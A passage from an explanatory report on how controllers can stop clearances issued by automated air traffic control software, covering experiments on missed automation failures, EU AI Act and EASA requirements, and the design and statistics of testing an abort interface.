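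It also matters which work controllers keep. De Rooij and colleagues cite research in which software detected conflicts and controllers resolved them, which left the controllers less aware of the situation and led to poorer solutions. Giving controllers complete flights avoids that split and should keep their skills in use, which prepares them well to take over another flight. But in the Delft trial it didn't keep their attention on the flights they had given away, so they could miss that one of those flights was in trouble.

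A second tool can do that. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 participants with software that resolved conflicts, software that only highlighted possible conflicts, or both. The automation failed only once, which is closer to real operations than repeated failures. The table compares the other groups with participants who had only the conflict-resolving software.

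| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution and highlighting | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Resolution and highlighting | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Participants also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighting kept working, a gain nearly as long as a thirty-second veto window. This remedy has the clearest experimental support of those discussed here, although the task was simplified.

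But in the same experiment, participants looked for conflicts where the highlighting directed them, and when it failed together with the resolution software, they did worse than people who had never had it. A centre that gives its controllers a second tool should therefore run that tool on separate data wherever possible. Otherwise both tools may miss the same error, as they would with the unentered climb.

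## What the rules require and how an abort interface is tested

European law already requires air traffic providers to show that new software is safe before controllers use it. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a provider that changes its equipment, its procedures or the work of its staff must assess the safety of the change. A 2023 regulation also requires an EASA certificate for ground equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft. A centre introducing veto mode would have to argue either that controllers can stop a bad clearance or that the system is safe even when they can't. These rules don't prescribe a particular abort control. More detailed texts are guidance, proposals, or law that applies to air traffic control only indirectly.

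### The "stop" button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal demand for an abort control. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
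- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The requirement to stop "in a safe state" is difficult to meet in air traffic control because, in a sector like the earlier one with 24 flights, stopping the software safely can still leave the traffic unsafe. A sensible rule would have to cover both the software and the traffic.

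Article 14 also allows the supplier to build some safeguards into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it. A supplier could deliver a reliable stop button on the condition that the centre accepts no more than 15 flights in the sector. If the centre later raised that limit to 24, the button would still work, but pressing it would no longer be safe.

### How Article 14 reaches air traffic control

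Article 14 doesn't apply directly to air traffic control systems. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is covered by product legislation that the Act lists. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* includes the EU's aviation regulation only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment. Even for those, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 14 isn't among them. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes the management of road traffic but not air traffic.

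The indirect route is Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation. When the European Commission writes detailed rules about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements, which include Article 14, "shall be taken into account" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 108*, a law firm's copy of the text). Among the provisions it amends is Article 43 of the aviation regulation, which covers air traffic providers and the organisations that design, make or maintain their systems (Gibraltar Laws (2018) reproduces the regulation's contents).

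In July 2026 the EU extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including those on controllers' licences and training. According to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lawmakers called the change a technical correction and left aviation's own authorities and approval procedures in place.

"Taken into account" is weaker than "complied with", so the Commission could, for example, require that a controller be able to take back any single flight from the software, but allow only a supervisor to halt the software for a whole sector. That would not be a literal stop button, but it might well be safer.

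Developers may also dispute what counts as a safety component. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) limit the term to systems the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Software that keeps aircraft apart should meet the definition, since separation is a safety function. An assistant like CODA, which may not handle separation, could fall outside it despite having a veto window. Because the definition depends on the provider's intention, a supplier has some reason to describe a tool that chooses clearances as a way of saving fuel.

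### What EASA asks of developers

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, is the most detailed text on override. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but developers can use it until formal rules exist. At level 2, where the software may choose and carry out actions, the user must keep "full oversight and override capability" at all times and remains accountable for the operation.

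Several of the paper's objectives bear on an abort:

- *Warning before the action.* If an action affects the operation, the user should receive information about it beforehand. EASA's example is software that can lower an aircraft's landing gear, which should inform the crew first because the gear changes how the aircraft flies.
- *A chance to check.* Where procedures require a second person to check a decision, the software should ask the user for that check and leave enough time to intervene, given how much there is to read and how critical the action is.
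- *Acting on a refusal.* The software must be able to process a rejected proposal and act on the rejection.
- *Withdrawal.* When something goes wrong, the software should identify whether it has stopped working, is giving bad output or is receiving unreliable data. It should also explain what the user will lose if it is switched off.

The warning requirement would close a gap in SESAR's level 3, which lets software act without announcing the action first. But EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations and would allow them to come afterwards. This seems right for two jets a minute from losing separation, but a controller can hardly use a veto without knowing what it is for, so the safety of the action can't depend on the controller in such cases.

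Another objective is that the software should detect poor decisions by the user in time-critical situations, alert the user and help. If a controller cancelled a turn that was keeping two jets apart, the software could warn that the jets were still converging. The warning would be useful after the cancellation, but not as a confirmation box before it.

Air traffic software has an assurance level that reflects how much harm a fault could do. EASA will initially refuse applications whose machine-learning parts fall in the two strictest levels, and software that separates aircraft by itself could easily belong there. In the paper, EASA also says that developers should not reduce the assurance level of the machine-learning parts, so a developer probably couldn't use a good abort control to justify building the software to a lower standard.

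### What EASA has proposed since

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists human oversight among the proposal's subjects. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and builds on the 2024 concept paper, so the objectives above are a reasonable guide to the eventual rules.

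The proposal wouldn't by itself change the rules for a control centre. EASA's plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, starts with a general framework and then adapts the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on air traffic providers, controllers' licences and ground equipment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to make those adaptations.

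That second proposal doesn't seem to have appeared by September 2026. At the end of May, the only 2026 entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes, and EASA's *NPA 2026-02* (2026) deals with environmental standards. EASA still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, and didn't mention a second one. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the phase of work that includes the rulemaking runs until 2027. Waller also names conflict detection and resolution as a use of AI in air traffic management.

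EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds level 3, the most autonomous level. An abort control does not apply at level 3B, for which Issue 2 gives the example of a fully autonomous sector. At level 3A, the control depends on an alert that brings the controller back in time to use it.

| Text | Status in autumn 2026 | What it means for an abort |
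|---|---|---|
| EU rules on air traffic providers and ground equipment | Binding | The provider must show that the system is safe, by whatever means |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies to air traffic control only through aviation rules | Override, and a stop that leaves a safe state |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Override at all times at level 2, with warning before actions |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | General specifications for levels 1 and 2 |
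| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Extends to level 3, where the human may be remote or absent |

EASA's September paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A regulator who acted on this warning would ask for measurements of controllers using the abort, as well as a demonstration that the button works.

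### Certification research and the United States

HUCAN, a research project in the SESAR programme, set out to develop a certification approach and guidelines for systems with advanced automation. *Innovative Approaches to Approval and Certification* (SESAR 3 JU, 2023), from the same programme, covers advanced automation and AI in aviation. Such research does not bind control centres, but it could influence how early developers have to start collecting evidence. That timing matters because an abort control costs much more to change once it is wired into a control room than while it is still a design.

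The United States doesn't appear to have a published equivalent of Article 14 for controllers' software. The FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, so it could require an abort control through its own orders and contracts instead of a general AI law. The autopilot rule covers only the cockpit, and since SMART sends no clearances, the FAA hasn't yet had to specify how a controller would stop a clearance issued by software.

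### Replacing "fool-proof" with claims that can fail

A test of an abort interface has to check five specific claims, each of which can fail while the others hold. Nobody can test the broader claim that an interface is fool-proof, because there is always another mistake that somebody might make.

| Claim | What counts as a failure | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The controller doesn't register the announcement while there is still time to respond | Controllers with a realistic workload |
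| Understood | The controller sees it but takes a bad clearance for a good one | Bad and good clearances, mixed |
| Reached | The controller decides to stop it but picks the wrong flight, or presses too late | Controllers, timed against the commit point |
| Effective | The screen shows "cancelled" but the message goes out, or the software sends another like it | Automated tests, in large numbers |
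| Safe afterwards | Aircraft lose separation, or the controller can't keep up, in the minutes that follow | A simulation that carries on after the abort |

If testers count each success rate only among the cases that passed the step before, they can multiply the rates. Suppose controllers notice 95% of bad announcements, understand 95% of those, and reach the right control in time in 99% of the cases they have understood. The control works 99.9% of the time, and the traffic stays safe after 95% of successful aborts. Then

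0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85.

About one bad clearance in seven still ends badly, even though each step fails at most 5% of the time. Making the button perfect would barely change this result, and a supplier who reports only that the button works has measured only the easiest step.

A usable requirement must also state the conditions under which it applies. For example, with 15 flights in the sector and a 30-second veto window, it might require controllers to stop at least 80% of dangerous clearances before the commit point and no more than 2% of sound ones, with no abort leading to a loss of separation within ten minutes. These figures are invented, but a test could show whether each part is met. The 2% limit is essential because a controller could otherwise meet the 80% target by cancelling every clearance.

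### Analysing each exchange on paper

Testing can start before anyone has built a prototype. A team of controllers, engineers and human-factors specialists lists every exchange between the controller and the software, and asks what would happen if each one were missing, wrong or late. Safety engineers ask similar questions in System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from MIT for finding ways a command can become dangerous.

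For the descent to flight level 320, part of the list might look like this:

| Exchange | If it is missing | If it is wrong | If it is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software announces the descent | The controller gets no chance to object | The label shows 320 but the message contains 310 | The countdown starts before the label appears |
| The controller cancels it | The software treats silence as consent | A different flight's clearance disappears | The message has already gone |
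| The system confirms the cancellation | The controller must assume that the message went out | The controller believes it was stopped when it wasn't | The controller calls the crew about a message they never received |
| The software offers to take the flight back | The controller may forget to return it | The same bad data produces the same bad clearance | The controller has planned around keeping the flight |

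Every box should lead to a design change or a test. If the label could show 320 while the message contains 310, the display should take the level from the message, not from the planning software. If the countdown could start early, the system should start it only after the display reports that the announcement is visible.

EASA's concept paper asks developers to anticipate common user errors during design and eliminate them. It predicts that slips, such as pressing the wrong control, will matter more as users spend more of their time acknowledging and approving the software's actions. An analysis done on paper is good for finding where a slip could do harm, but it can't show how often controllers will make one, and it covers only the problems the analysts thought of.

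### Inserting failures in a simulator

Next, controllers work realistic traffic in a simulator while experimenters insert bad clearances at chosen moments. The software records when each announcement appears, when the controller looks at it, what they press and when the message would have gone out. The simulation should continue for at least ten minutes after an abort, since a controller who cancels correctly may still have trouble with the replacement clearance.

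The test should include different kinds of failure. A bad clearance might come from a climb that nobody entered in the system, a wrong altitude or a closed military area. The experimenters should also include good clearances that look odd, to see whether controllers stop them needlessly. In other runs, they should block the cancel command to see whether the controller notices the missing confirmation and picks up the radio. At least one bad clearance should arrive while the controller is talking to another flight.

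Suppose 20 controllers each handle 200 machine clearances, of which five are bad. Together they have 100 chances to catch a bad clearance. If they stop 90 in time, the estimated catch rate is 90%, and if the 100 cases are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 84%. An experiment of this size is manageable and could show that a design meets an 80% requirement.

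But one clearance in 40 was bad, compared with one in 1,000 in the earlier invented example. After the second bad clearance, a controller will be looking for the third. The best available correction is to schedule the first bad clearance late in the session, after a long run of good ones, and to report its results separately. This leaves only 20 cases, one per controller. Even if all 20 were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

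### Shadow running

In shadow running, the software receives live traffic data and chooses clearances but doesn't send them. Controllers work as normal, and analysts later examine what the software would have done. This exposes the software to real weather, slow pilots and missing entries, which simulators tend to leave out. At 5,000 clearances a day, it also builds up a large record quickly.

The record becomes harder to interpret each time the controller and the software disagree. If the software would have had the second airliner descend but the controller turns the first one, the traffic follows the controller's plan from then on, and nobody sees how the software's plan would have ended. Analysts can copy the situation into a simulator at that moment and let the software continue, but then they are relying on simulated pilots again.

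Ordinary shadow running doesn't test the abort either, because there is nothing to stop. A centre could add a second controller at a separate desk, who sees the announcements with their countdowns and vetoes them as if they were real. This would test whether the second controller notices bad clearances, understands them and reaches the abort control in time, with real traffic on the screen. It would probably overstate the controller's performance, because the second controller has no aircraft to talk to. It also wouldn't show whether the traffic stays safe after an abort.

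After shadow running, the log of rejections in approval mode provides the first evidence from controllers with their full workload.

### Project Bluebird's examination for AI controllers

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has gone furthest in testing AI agents the way human controllers are tested. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell et al., January 2026) describes a framework for assessing AI agents with the regulated simulator exercises that trainee controllers face. Expert instructors help judge the agents.

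Assessment by an instructor is a better test than counting how many conflicts an agent resolves in a simplified game. An instructor can mark down a clearance that keeps two aircraft apart but creates problems for the next sector, or a legal one that no pilot would expect. The assessment also gives results in terms that regulators already use, and it helps estimate how often the software makes a bad choice for the earlier formula for dangerous clearances.

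The exercises test whether the candidate can control traffic, not how many of an agent's bad choices a controller would stop. An agent could do very well in them while giving a supervising controller no warning of what it was about to do. An agent's pass may also mean less than a trainee's. Instructors have decades of experience of how people who do well in a set of exercises are likely to cope with unfamiliar traffic. They have no such experience with AI agents, which may fail in situations that look easy to an instructor.

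A later stage of controller training would be a closer model for testing an abort. Once trainees handle live traffic, a qualified instructor sits beside them and can take over the radio. Testers could put an instructor beside an AI agent in a simulator, have the agent make occasional deliberate mistakes, and measure how late the instructor can step in and still keep the aircraft apart.

The comparison would also show what the instructor loses when software replaces the trainee. A trainee hesitates, looks at the wrong part of the screen or starts a sentence badly, and the instructor can correct the clearance as soon as the pilot hears it. Software that sends a data link message gives none of these warning signs, so the announcement on the display has to replace them.

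### What a clean record proves

If an abort never fails in 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. Statisticians ask how high the rate could be before 300 tests without a failure would be surprising.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

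(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If one abort in 150 failed, 300 trials in a row would still succeed about 13% of the time.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence | Time needed at 5,000 clearances a day |
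|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | About an hour and a half |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Just over half a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 600 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | More than 1,600 years |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would then need roughly 474 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back below 1%. They have to decide the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep testing until the figures look good.

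The trials also have to be independent, which is rare when they involve people. If ten controllers each do 30 trials, a controller who misses one announcement in a corner of the screen will probably miss others there. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's results are. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the 300 trials count as only about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%. Recruiting more controllers helps more than giving the same ten extra trials.

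These numbers are enough to find common failures. In the *Red Alert* experiment, controllers missed 42% of the blinking alerts. At that rate, the chance of no misses in ten independent trials is below 1%. Automated tests of the cancel command can also set very low upper limits on its failure rate, because a computer can send 30,000 dummy clearances overnight and check that every one stops.

If the software is as reliable as its developers hope, dangerous clearances will be too rare to measure quickly. Showing that fewer than one clearance in a million is dangerous would take 600 days of shadow running without a dangerous one. After any major software update, the earlier days might no longer count. A centre that installed a new version every three months would never complete 600 days on one version.

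An abort control appears to offer a way around this. If shadow running shows that fewer than one clearance in a million is dangerous, and simulator trials show that controllers stop at least 80% of dangerous ones, then fewer than one in 5 million should get past them. At 5,000 clearances a day, that is fewer than one every 1,000 days. The centre could establish this rate without waiting for 15 million clean clearances.

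The multiplication is valid only if the bad clearances in the simulator resemble the ones the software will produce. Experimenters insert the mistakes they can think of, such as a wrong level or a climb that was never entered. A mistake that has gone undetected through design reviews and 600 days of shadow running is likely to be one that nobody thought of, and controllers may catch far fewer than 80% of those.
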